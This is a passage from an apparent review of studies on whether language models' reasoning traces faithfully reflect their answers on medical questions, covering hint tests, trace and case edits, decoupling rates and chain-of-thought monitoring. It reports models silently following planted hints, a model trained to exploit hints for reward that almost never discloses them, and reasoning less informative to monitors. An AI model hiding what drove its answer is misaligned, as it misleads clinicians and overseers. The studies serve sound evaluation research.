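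o1 comes out worst by design, because these are the questions it failed. The more interesting result is how differently the models failed on the same question. One question required the model to connect an immune deficiency with coeliac disease, coeliac disease with poor absorption of vitamin E, and the lack of vitamin E with anaemia and unsteady movement. o1 considered the immune deficiency and knew what a lack of vitamin E does, but it never connected the two. o3-mini chose another option because it was the only one that mentioned antibodies. A clinician could spot o3-mini's shortcut without knowing the answer, whereas o1's missing link is visible only to someone who already knows the connection.

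The three studies' error categories do not match well. Moëll and colleagues file R1's choice of surgery for the blocked artery under both protocol violation and omission bias. Xu and colleagues would probably call it an omission of essential care, and Liu and colleagues a misapplied guideline. The three studies' counts therefore cannot be meaningfully added together, although all three found that models often overlook or misjudge an important detail.

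### Flawed reasons behind correct answers

An analysis of wrong answers cannot show how often a model reaches the right answer for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues call these cases "silent failures" and acknowledge that their classification misses them. Moëll and colleagues examined R1's correct answers and judged the reasoning sound, but they describe only a few of the 93 in detail.

An evaluation of an older model suggests that silent failures can be common. *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, on diagnostic picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its accuracy was at expert level, but roughly 30% of its correct answers came with a flawed rationale. It misdescribed the image more often than it made mistakes in reasoning or medical knowledge.

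GPT-4V was not a reasoning model, and its rationales were justifications it gave for its answers, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about the traces of current models. It is still a good reason to have experts read a sample of correct answers as well as all the wrong ones.

### Whether good structure predicts a correct answer

There is only weak evidence that well-structured traces are more likely to end in correct answers, so a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis can't rely on structure to spot a wrong one. Xu and colleagues found that all four models approached cases in much the same order as a physician would, summarising the history, picking out the main signs, proposing a diagnosis and then comparing the options. The models followed this order whether they were right or wrong, and their errors came from missed clues or poor choices within it.

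The pancreatic study also supports this, since R1's reasoning scores stayed between 4 and 5 while its accuracy scores ranged from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues had both scores for every question but do not report the correlation between them. They note that o1 sometimes gave an accurate answer without a coherent reasoning process, and suggest that it may reason in ways its text does not show. A simpler explanation is that the raters saw only the filtered version of its reasoning.

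One small test appears to show the opposite. Moëll and colleagues gave GPT-4o the seven questions that R1 had failed and asked it to write out its thinking before answering. A physician judged whether each text represented the problem properly, listed diagnoses with a basis in physiology, and followed guideline logic when choosing what to do. Six texts met all three criteria, and the one that did not came with the only wrong answer. But the third criterion largely assesses the answer itself, so a text that chose the wrong treatment would fail it however well the rest was organised.

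Poor structure does not reliably indicate a wrong answer either. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 recent models on 29 standardised cases presented in stages. The models did best on the final diagnosis and on management, and worst at the start, when they often settled on one diagnosis too soon instead of keeping several open. A model that does this can be right in most ordinary cases and still give a doctor little help with an unusual patient for whom the first diagnosis considered is wrong.

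In a proper test, raters would see traces from both right and wrong answers, without the answer key, and score only the traces' structure. Researchers could then compare the scores for right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty.

### Separating length, disclosure and quality

R1's large lead in the pancreatic study could come from better reasoning, from longer text, or from disclosure, since DeepSeek shows the trace and OpenAI shows only a filtered version. Disclosure probably explains much of the lead, and it may also explain much of R1's lead in the ophthalmologists' assessment in Zou and colleagues' study. When raters compared finished texts from both models, R1 led by only half a point for comprehensiveness in the pancreatic study and 0.2 points overall in neuroradiology. When they compared R1's trace with OpenAI's filtered version, R1 received full marks 15 times as often.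 Because the scales and raters differed, subtracting one gap from the other would not show how much disclosure contributed.

Answer length can affect ratings. The comprehensiveness scale in the pancreatic study reserves its top score for answers that provide additional insights, which favours longer answers. o1 had been prompted to be brief, so it may have lost marks for following the instruction. In neuroradiology, R1 kept to the word limit in 90% of its texts and o1 in only 50%, so R1's small lead probably did not come from exceeding the limit.

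A longer trace may be a sign that the answer is wrong. Moëll and colleagues found that R1's traces averaged 3,648 characters when the answer was right and 8,118 when it was wrong. They suggest treating traces under about 5,000 characters as more trustworthy. The difference is large, but it is based on seven wrong answers, and the limit comes from the same data. Based on the reported average and spread, roughly 20 of the 93 traces with correct answers were probably longer than 5,000 characters. Even if all seven wrong answers had traces over the limit, a doctor using it would have questioned about three correct answers for each wrong one.

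Difficulty may explain the pattern, since hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. On the 37 questions that o1 had failed, R1's traces averaged 11,055 characters, about three times the average for its correct answers in the earlier study. For a smaller model derived from R1, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between trace length and whether the answer was right. They also lengthened that model's traces by amplifying internal signals associated with reasoning. On MedQA, mild amplification raised accuracy from 56.8% to 59.7%. Stronger amplification added about a thousand tokens to the average trace, and accuracy fell to 58.9%.

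R1 would be a good model for separating these effects, because its full trace is available. Researchers could give one group of clinicians the full trace, a second group a summary like those that providers show, and a third group an excerpt of the trace as long as the summary. All three groups would see the same answers, so any difference in ratings between the second and third groups would come from summarising, and any difference between the first and third would come from the full trace's extra length and the content that the excerpt leaves out.

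Even a clean result would leave faithfulness untested. Afolabi and colleagues, who also collected ratings from physicians and laypeople, tested it by removing steps.

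## Planted hints and whether the trace admits them

A clinician rating a trace cannot see an influence the model left out. In a hint test, researchers supply the influence themselves, so they know what a complete trace must mention.

### How a hint test works

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with nothing added. This is its baseline answer.
2. The researchers ask the same question again with a cue that favours a different option, usually a wrong one.
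3. If the model moves to the cued option, they count a switch. If it keeps its answer or moves to some other option, the case drops out.
4. For each switch, a person or a program checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

The result is a fraction:

mention rate = switches whose trace mentions the cue / all switches

In the red-eye case, the model answers angle closure when it has no hint. The researchers might then add a note from the referring doctor, "I suspect uveitis." If the model switches to uveitis but its trace mentions only the redness and the pain, the trace omits the note that changed the answer.

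Suppose a model answers 200 questions with such notes, switches its answer on 60 and mentions the note in 15 of those traces. Its mention rate is 15/60, or 25%. A second model switches on only 10 and mentions the note twice, for a rate of 20%. The second model's rate is slightly lower, but it followed a note without mentioning it only 8 times, compared with 45 for the first. A doctor choosing between them would need to know how often each model follows such cues as well as how often it mentions them.

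Models sometimes change their answers even without a cue. If 6 of the first model's 45 silent switches would have happened anyway, the cue didn't cause them and there was nothing to disclose, so the rate should be 15/54, or 28%. Researchers can estimate the number of such switches by asking the question twice without the cue.

### The first results

The test is older than reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with models that wrote out steps on request. They gave the models worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

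Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. In Young's account of the study, Chen, Benton and colleagues planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions from the public sets MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

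In the same study, training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often the trace mentioned the hints, but the gains then levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Hints in medical questions

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, applied the test to 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions. They based most of the questions on Chinese medical textbooks and licensing exams and took 500 from MedMCQA. Their seven kinds of hints included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each hint came in two versions that favoured different options. An LLM judge decided whether each model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Afolabi and colleagues, who also tested the effect of removing reasoning steps, planted hints in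 medical questions too.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had the highest disclosure scores, up to 84% depending on the hint. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored only about 20% to 30%, although it resisted hints better than the open models. It was also the most accurate of the seven models on questions without hints (82.8%), while QwQ-32B was the least (78.2%). Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often declined to write out its reasoning.

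The average score across models was below 10% for hints that placed the answer in structured background information and for hints that referred to the model's earlier answer. These two results are hard to interpret because the text describes the score as a share of switches, but the published formula divides by all the hinted questions. For the invented model above, the formula would change the score from 15/60 to 15/200, or 7.5%.

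The difference matters most for the earlier-answer hint, which rarely changed an answer. The printed formula gives such a hint a low score even if models always mention it, whereas the description bases the score on the few answers that changed. QwQ-32B's 84% suggests that the description is right, because under the printed formula the model would have to follow that hint at least 84% of the time, and Ji and colleagues call QwQ-32B more resistant than average.

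### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* covers more reasoning models than the earlier studies. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from nine model families. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, each with six kinds of hints pointing to the same wrong option. Four kinds attributed the option to a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, the automated grading system, or a stolen answer key. Another put the option in a data tag, and the last moved it to position A.

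The models switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model. Excluding the position hint, which adds no text for a trace to mention, left 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. QwQ-32B, which led the medical comparison, had the second-lowest rate, at 56.3%. Its medical lead may have had more to do with the models it was compared with, several of which were not reasoning models.

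A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% for R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's rose from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

A model with a higher acknowledgment rate could still leave more switches unacknowledged if it switched more often. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of its 1,308 switches, which leaves about 415 unacknowledged. Seed-1.6-Flash had by far the lowest rate, but it switched only 612 times and left about 369 unacknowledged.

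R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the R1 version he used may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria, a difference that turned out to matter a great deal.

### When does a trace count as mentioning a hint?

Young also ran a second classifier on the same 10,276 switches. It first searched each trace for telling phrases, such as a reference to what the professor said, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Only traces without a match went to a panel of three LLM judges. This classifier put the overall rate at 82.6%, about 13 percentage points higher than Claude's.

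| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines the disagreement. For the professor hint, 883 of 2,034 traces passed the phrase search or the panel but failed with Claude, and only 2 did the reverse. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, which means almost no agreement. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search passes the trace because it mentions the professor, but Claude fails it because the trace presents the answer as the result of the model's own analysis.

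Young considers both verdicts defensible. Claude's seems to me the better measure of faithfulness, because the model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. But the looser count is closer to what a doctor needs, because she can learn from the trace that someone had suggested B and ask what the model would have answered otherwise.

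The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts. The evidence for improvement between generations at DeepSeek and Qwen is stronger, since the improvement appears with both classifiers.

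Young also reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but his breakdown by hint type works out to about 82%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. He had no human labels to show which classifier came closer to a careful reader's judgement.

### Mentions in the trace and in the answer

Young found a much larger gap between the trace and the final answer with a simple keyword count. On average, hint-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. R1 used them in 95.5% of its traces and 72.5% of its answers.

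Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the counts don't establish this. A trace that contains the word "professor" may only be repeating the question, and an answer may omit the hint because it is short and nobody asked for its sources. Whatever the cause, the stated justification is a poor way to detect such influences. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a gap in the same direction between traces and answers on medical questions.

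### Hints that act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava's objection is that a trace can omit a hint and still help to produce the answer. They tested this by swapping traces. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint present, kept only the texts that never mentioned it, and attached them to the question without the hint. With P as the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

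indirect effect = P(plain question, hinted trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)

direct effect = P(hinted question, plain trace) − P(plain question, plain trace)

Suppose P is 10% with the plain question and the plain trace. If replacing only the trace with the hinted one raises P to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. If adding the hint only to the question raises P to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. The hint then affects the answer both through the trace and independently of it.

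Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect with the professor hint in all three small models on all three question sets. This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning which omits a hint is always written after the fact. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-32B, the only model in their study that writes long traces by default. Its traces had an indirect effect with the professor hint on the one question set where Zaman and Srivastava could measure it. With a hint in a data tag, the effect was negative, meaning the traces made the model less likely to give the hinted answer.

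They also took traces that had not mentioned the hint and replaced each one entirely with three dots, to see whether the model still gave the hinted answer. With the professor hint, Qwen3-32B changed its answer in 31 of 55 cases on one question set but in 13 of 110 on another. With the data tag, it changed 36 of 146 answers on the first set and none of 160 on the second. Many of these traces apparently did not affect the answer, though some did.

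They sampled 128 responses per question to see whether more attempts would bring out an omitted hint, and estimated how often at least one of *k* responses that switched answers would mention it. With the professor hint, the estimate reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other two hints, data tags and black squares marking the suggested option, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint.

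The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that mentions a hint in one attempt out of eight, at random, will mention it at least once in 16 attempts with probability:

1 − (7/8)^16 ≈ 0.88

A doctor normally reads one trace, which would omit the hint seven times out of eight. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise with more attempts counts against random disclosure, but random disclosure also produces a steady rise. A model whose traces almost never include that kind of hint would also produce the nearly flat curves.

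Their judge was also weak, finding only 31% of the real acknowledgements in 100 cases they labelled by hand, so their mention rates are probably too low. They repeated the three-dots test on texts that contained none of the hint's words and found the same pattern.

So the data support their narrower criticism that an unmentioned hint does not prove the trace played no role, but not the hope that models will generally mention omitted hints if they have more room to explain. In most of the small models' results with data tags and black squares, the hint stayed unmentioned however many attempts the model had.

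### Easy hints and hard problems

A model can use a hint such as "the professor thinks it's B" without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) that one should therefore not expect such a hint to appear in the trace. It predicted that traces would reveal more when the model had to work out the hint.

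METR first repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got matching results. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts and whose answers they could hardly guess. The researchers wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty for these problems. If a model given a hint now got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the hint. One hint was an email exchange containing a brainteaser, with the remark that adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the answer to the mathematics problem.

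Among 21,272 responses to hints that the models could not use without written steps, METR found three that plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the hint. This low count depends on a relaxed definition, under which a trace passed if it contained every major step from the hint to the answer, even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the hint, traces often failed, even for complex hints. The models also tended to ignore hints, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them follow more, which may also have made the traces more likely to mention the hints.

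Dhoot (2026), in the forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports a similar pattern in 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in its trace more often than it chose that option without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5.

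Dhoot's complex hints required a calculation. One numbered the letters of the alphabet from 0 and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C. With hints like this, silent following rose by at most 5 points. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to use the hints or may have ignored them. The post has not been peer reviewed, and each model answered only 60 questions.

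He also tested whether models hide a hint whenever they can use it without written steps. In every combination of model and task, including those where the model needed no written steps, models failed to mention fewer than 30% of the hints they followed. Needing the steps therefore cannot be the only reason models disclose hints. If they disclose them partly out of habit, training could change that.

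The data thus also support the second criticism, within limits. Low mention rates for easy hints are weak evidence about problems on which the model has to write out its work. But the boundary between easy and hard depends on the model. Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without written steps, while most of the other models could not, so a more capable model may not need to write out its work on a problem where a weaker one does. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's own tests had found the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra substantially less informative to monitors than that of earlier models.

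For a doctor, the easy hints may matter most. METR is mainly concerned with models that plan something complicated, such as sabotage, which probably requires written steps. A model needs no written steps to adopt a diagnosis that is named in a referral letter, mentioned by a patient who read about it online, or left over from a previous admission. These cues resemble the professor and earlier-answer hints, which had the lowest mention rates under Claude's stricter reading.

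A model can also disguise its use of a hint more easily in medicine, because it can nearly always find some symptoms that fit a wrong diagnosis it adopted from a referral letter. In mathematics, a model that cannot solve a hard problem will struggle to write a convincing derivation of the hinted number, which helps explain why METR could build a detector that caught 99% of hint use from the trace.

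## Edited cases and edited traces in medical tests

A hint test adds a cue to the question, while an edit test changes the existing case or trace. Researchers can edit the trace and let the model continue from the changed text, which tests whether the written steps influence the answer. They can also edit the case and have the model solve it again from the beginning, which tests whether the reasoning and the answer follow the facts about the patient. In the red-eye case, a trace edit would change "mid-dilated" to "small" in the model's trace, and a case edit would make the same change in the description of the patient.

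The same model can do badly on the edited-trace test and well on the edited-case test. It might keep its diagnosis when a word in its trace is altered, because the case still describes the true finding, but change it when the case itself describes a small pupil.

### The first trace edits

The medical studies adapted a method from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences of reasoning, on request, before it answered a multiple-choice question. They changed that reasoning in four ways:

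1. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest.
3. They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
4. They replaced all of it with dots.

One question stated that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the correct figure in the question, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

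The effect of the reasoning depended on the task. It changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on a set of algebra problems, but in less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 28% of the algebra problems right and 96% of the easiest science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on written steps when it can't answer correctly without them. If so, current models, which score about 90% on a medical exam, are unlikely to rely much on written steps there.

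Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which counts against the idea that its phrasing carried hidden information. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to reason less faithfully.

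They were careful about what the edits can establish. A model may accurately describe how it reached an answer even if it writes the reasoning afterwards, and reasoning that influences the answer may still be misleading. They could not check for either possibility because they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

Both main edits can also give misleading results in practice. Cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so a changed answer may only mean that the model lost a fact recorded there. *CRoS* (2026) demonstrates the problem by using the tests as training rewards. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut learned to write shorter, less informative reasoning, while those rewarded for changing them after an inserted mistake explored and corrected themselves less. The second result matters for reasoning models, whose traces often go back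 over earlier steps. A model that corrects an inserted mistake will keep its answer, and the test will count that answer as independent of the trace.

### Blanking out the findings a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA. The prompt asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage in the question, asked the model again, and counted the step that used the quotation as causal if the answer changed. This edits the case, although they call it removing a reasoning step. The model solved the altered question from scratch, without seeing its earlier reasoning.

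| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

About nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the models often justified their answers after the fact.

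Their own example suggests another explanation. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusually large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. One edit blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reported that he had been in hospital several times for bacterial infections, so the model still had this information. Even without either mention, his hair and blood cells would have supported the same diagnosis.

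A competent doctor would keep the diagnosis too, and nobody would conclude that the infections had played no part in her reasoning. If any two of three findings are enough for a diagnosis, removing one at a time never changes the answer, and the test counts all three as irrelevant. Single removals therefore cannot distinguish a useless reason from a redundant one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that this makes their figure a lower bound. Removing findings in pairs, or all at once, would give a better estimate.

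All three models did worse without the findings they had cited. Jiang and colleagues also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, and repeat this in a milder form, that removals helped about as often as they harmed. The stronger claim would be strong evidence against the cited reasons, but the two rates in the table are percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers to lose and only 8 wrong ones to correct. A typical removal therefore lost it 5% of the 92, or between four and five answers, and corrected 31% of the 8, or two to three. By the same calculation, Claude lost about nine and gained two, and Gemini lost eight and gained two. These numbers match the falls in accuracy in the table.

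The prompt also limits the experiment, which tested only the explanations that the researchers had requested in a fixed format, not any hidden reasoning. A finding could have played a large part in ChatGPT-5's hidden trace without appearing among the five quotations, or been quoted despite playing little part in the trace.

### Positions, hints and ratings

The second experiment tested whether the position of the right answer could influence the same models. Each prompt contained three solved examples, all with B as the answer. When the right answer to the test question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and they were slightly more accurate than without the pattern. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but there was nothing to disclose because it had almost no effect.

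The third experiment gave the models an explicit hint, a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. Afolabi and colleagues point out that models trained to follow instructions may well comply with such a line, but argue that a safe medical system has to check it.

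ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never acknowledged a wrong hint. Claude acknowledged 51 of 100, but it chose the hinted option in about 80% of cases whether or not it acknowledged the hint. Claude never mentioned a correct hint, perhaps because it commented only when a hint conflicted with the answer it would otherwise have given, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment counted acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "the hint suggests" and limited each model's reasoning to two to four sentences, so the counts may miss subtler acknowledgements. Still, a doctor reading ChatGPT-5's explanations would have seen no sign that the answers came from a line in the prompt.

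In the last experiment, the models answered 30 questions posted on r/AskDocs, a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
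| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians found the three models about equally logical but clearly different in accuracy and completeness. The laypeople trusted all three about equally. The laypeople's trust in an answer had little or no correlation with how accurate the physicians considered it for ChatGPT-5 (0.03) and Claude (0.12), but the correlation for Gemini was 0.47. The laypeople also found ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Some of these results could be due to chance, because there were 30 answers per model and many correlations were calculated.

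The average of the five physicians' scores had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.49. For a single physician's score, it would be about 0.16.

Afolabi and colleagues call the physicians' scores ratings of faithfulness, but the physicians could not see what had produced an answer. The prompt asked for a concise reply without unnecessary detail, so the physicians weren't rating step-by-step reasoning either. The questions also differed from those in the other three experiments, so the ratings cannot show whether the explanations that failed the hint test would have looked convincing.

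### Thirty kinds of edit

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that edited both cases and traces. Its team is different from the one that tested models on the Chinese eye exam. The researchers gave 14 models up to 200 questions from each of four medical question sets and collected about 364,000 responses. Seventeen of their 30 edits changed the trace, for example by cutting it, deleting a step, swapping two steps or altering a number. The other 13 changed the case. These included removing a sentence, adding an irrelevant one, changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, and reversing a word such as "mild" or "acute".

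In the researchers' main example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has to choose the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. It reasons that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chooses it. The researchers then change "acute" to "chronic", so the question is no longer about an illness of recent climbers but about a disease of people who have lived at altitude for years. The model's new reasoning is still about acute mountain sickness and ends with the same drug. Acetazolamide is arguably still the best of the four options, because doctors have also used it for the chronic form. But a doctor who read the reasoning would see that it was about the wrong disease.

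For each edit to age, sex, a negation or a severity word, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the new trace mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed, which gives four combinations. Eleven models had traces to examine. The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Trace mentions the edit | Answer changes | All 11 models | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
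| Yes | No | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| No | No | 72.9% | 50.9% |
| No | Yes | 16.6% | 35.8% |

The third row shows what they call the decoupling rate, the share of cases in which the trace did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same, as with mountain sickness. This rate was 72.9%. Because a trace could reflect a change without repeating the new word, an LLM judge also assessed whether the reasoning used the change. The rate barely moved, at 74.3%. The judge agreed reasonably well with one author's labels on 122 cases (kappa 0.75).

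Distilled R1 had a lower rate, 50.9%, but mostly because more of its cases fell in the worst row, where the answer changed although the trace never mentioned the edit (35.8%). Its traces missed the edit in 86.7% of cases (the last two rows combined), compared with 89.5% for all 11 models. Its answer and trace responded together more often than average, but in only 7.5% of cases. HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical reasoning model, had a decoupling rate of 79.5%, above the group average.

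### How much the decoupling rate means

Keeping the answer is a fault only if the edit should have changed it. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought the right answer had clearly changed. Xu and colleagues use this to defend their measure, since a model can show that it read the edit without changing its answer. But it also means that the models were usually right to keep their answers, so the only fault left in the 72.9% is that the trace doesn't mention the edit.

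Failing to mention an edit isn't always a fault either. If an edit turned the woman with the red eye into a man, a sound trace could discuss the pressure and the pupil without mentioning the patient's sex, and it would count as decoupled. Judging by how often each edit could be applied, changes of age or sex probably made up more than half of the edits behind the 72.9%. Some of these changes matter a great deal, such as turning a 70-year-old into an 8-year-old, and others hardly matter. The rate would be more convincing if it covered only edits that clinicians thought any good explanation had to mention.

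The clinicians' figure is also less reliable than it looks. The two clinicians agreed that the right answer was unaffected in only 60.4% of the questions, and the stricter one called 38.1% ambiguous. About a quarter of the sample came from edits that added an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer. The stricter clinician also judged 26.9% of the edited questions clinically invalid. This is plausible because one edit changed "presents with" to "does not present with", and few case descriptions still make sense after that change.

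The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that had changed after an edit. They agreed that 13.3% of the changes were harmful; individually, one called 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%. In one harmful change, a model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic details.

Xu and colleagues offer two further arguments that don't depend on what the trace mentions. First, damaging the trace hardly affected accuracy, with a median change of about zero across the 14 models. Second, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave no advantage over asking for the answer alone in the nine open models that were not trained as reasoning models. Llama-3.1-8B was 12 points less accurate when it wrote out its steps.

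The damaged traces are weaker evidence than they appear, mainly because the model could still see the question. When it met a broken argument, it could go back to the case and solve it again. This shows that it could do without the trace, but not that the original trace had played no part in its answer. Average accuracy can also hide many changed answers. Mistral-7B changed its answer after 30% of the cuts and 22% of the deleted steps, yet its accuracy rose slightly because corrected answers slightly outnumbered new errors. The larger Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer less often, after 17% of cuts and 5% of deletions.

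Some of the edits also did trivial damage. The edit meant to replace a decisive detail slightly changed an arbitrary number in the trace, so it could turn "Step 2" into "Step 4" without affecting the medical content.

The two reasoning models kept their original answer after a cut in 93% of cases, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had committed to it early. But a question counted if the answer stayed the same after any one of three cuts, and the mildest cut left three quarters of the trace, which might already state the diagnosis. If it does, an unchanged answer does not show that the model had chosen it before starting to write. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of unfinished clinical reasoning, checks for this by reading off the diagnosis that a partial trace already states, whereas in Lanham and colleagues' test the model has to produce an answer from the partial trace.

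*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses better-controlled trace edits. It leaves the question unchanged and inserts a thought at the start of the model's trace, so any change in the answer must come from the insertion. The insertions influenced the models' outputs, and the models did not report this when asked. This is direct evidence that the text of a trace can affect the output, although the inserted thought was not the model's own.

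Linzmayer and Elhadad use the model's own words in a trace swap like Zaman and Srivastava's, but on medical questions. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence and sampled 30 answers from each shortened version. Comparing the answers across cuts shows where the misleading sentence's influence built up. The same procedure could test a sound trace by removing the decisive finding from the case and checking how far the trace leads the model to the right answer.

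The choice of models also limits how far the 72.9% decoupling rate applies. All 11 models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and several were poor at the task. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B wrote only about 21 words on average, too few to mention much, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 68.5%. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers stored only the answers, so there is no decoupling rate for any commercial model. Lanham and colleagues' results on model size give no reason to expect larger models to depend more on their traces, but the 72.9% does not measure the systems doctors use in late 2026.

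Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the choice of answer, which is a more modest definition than their title suggests. They accept that such a trace may describe the process accurately and may still help a reader check the answer.

### Are correct answers less faithful?

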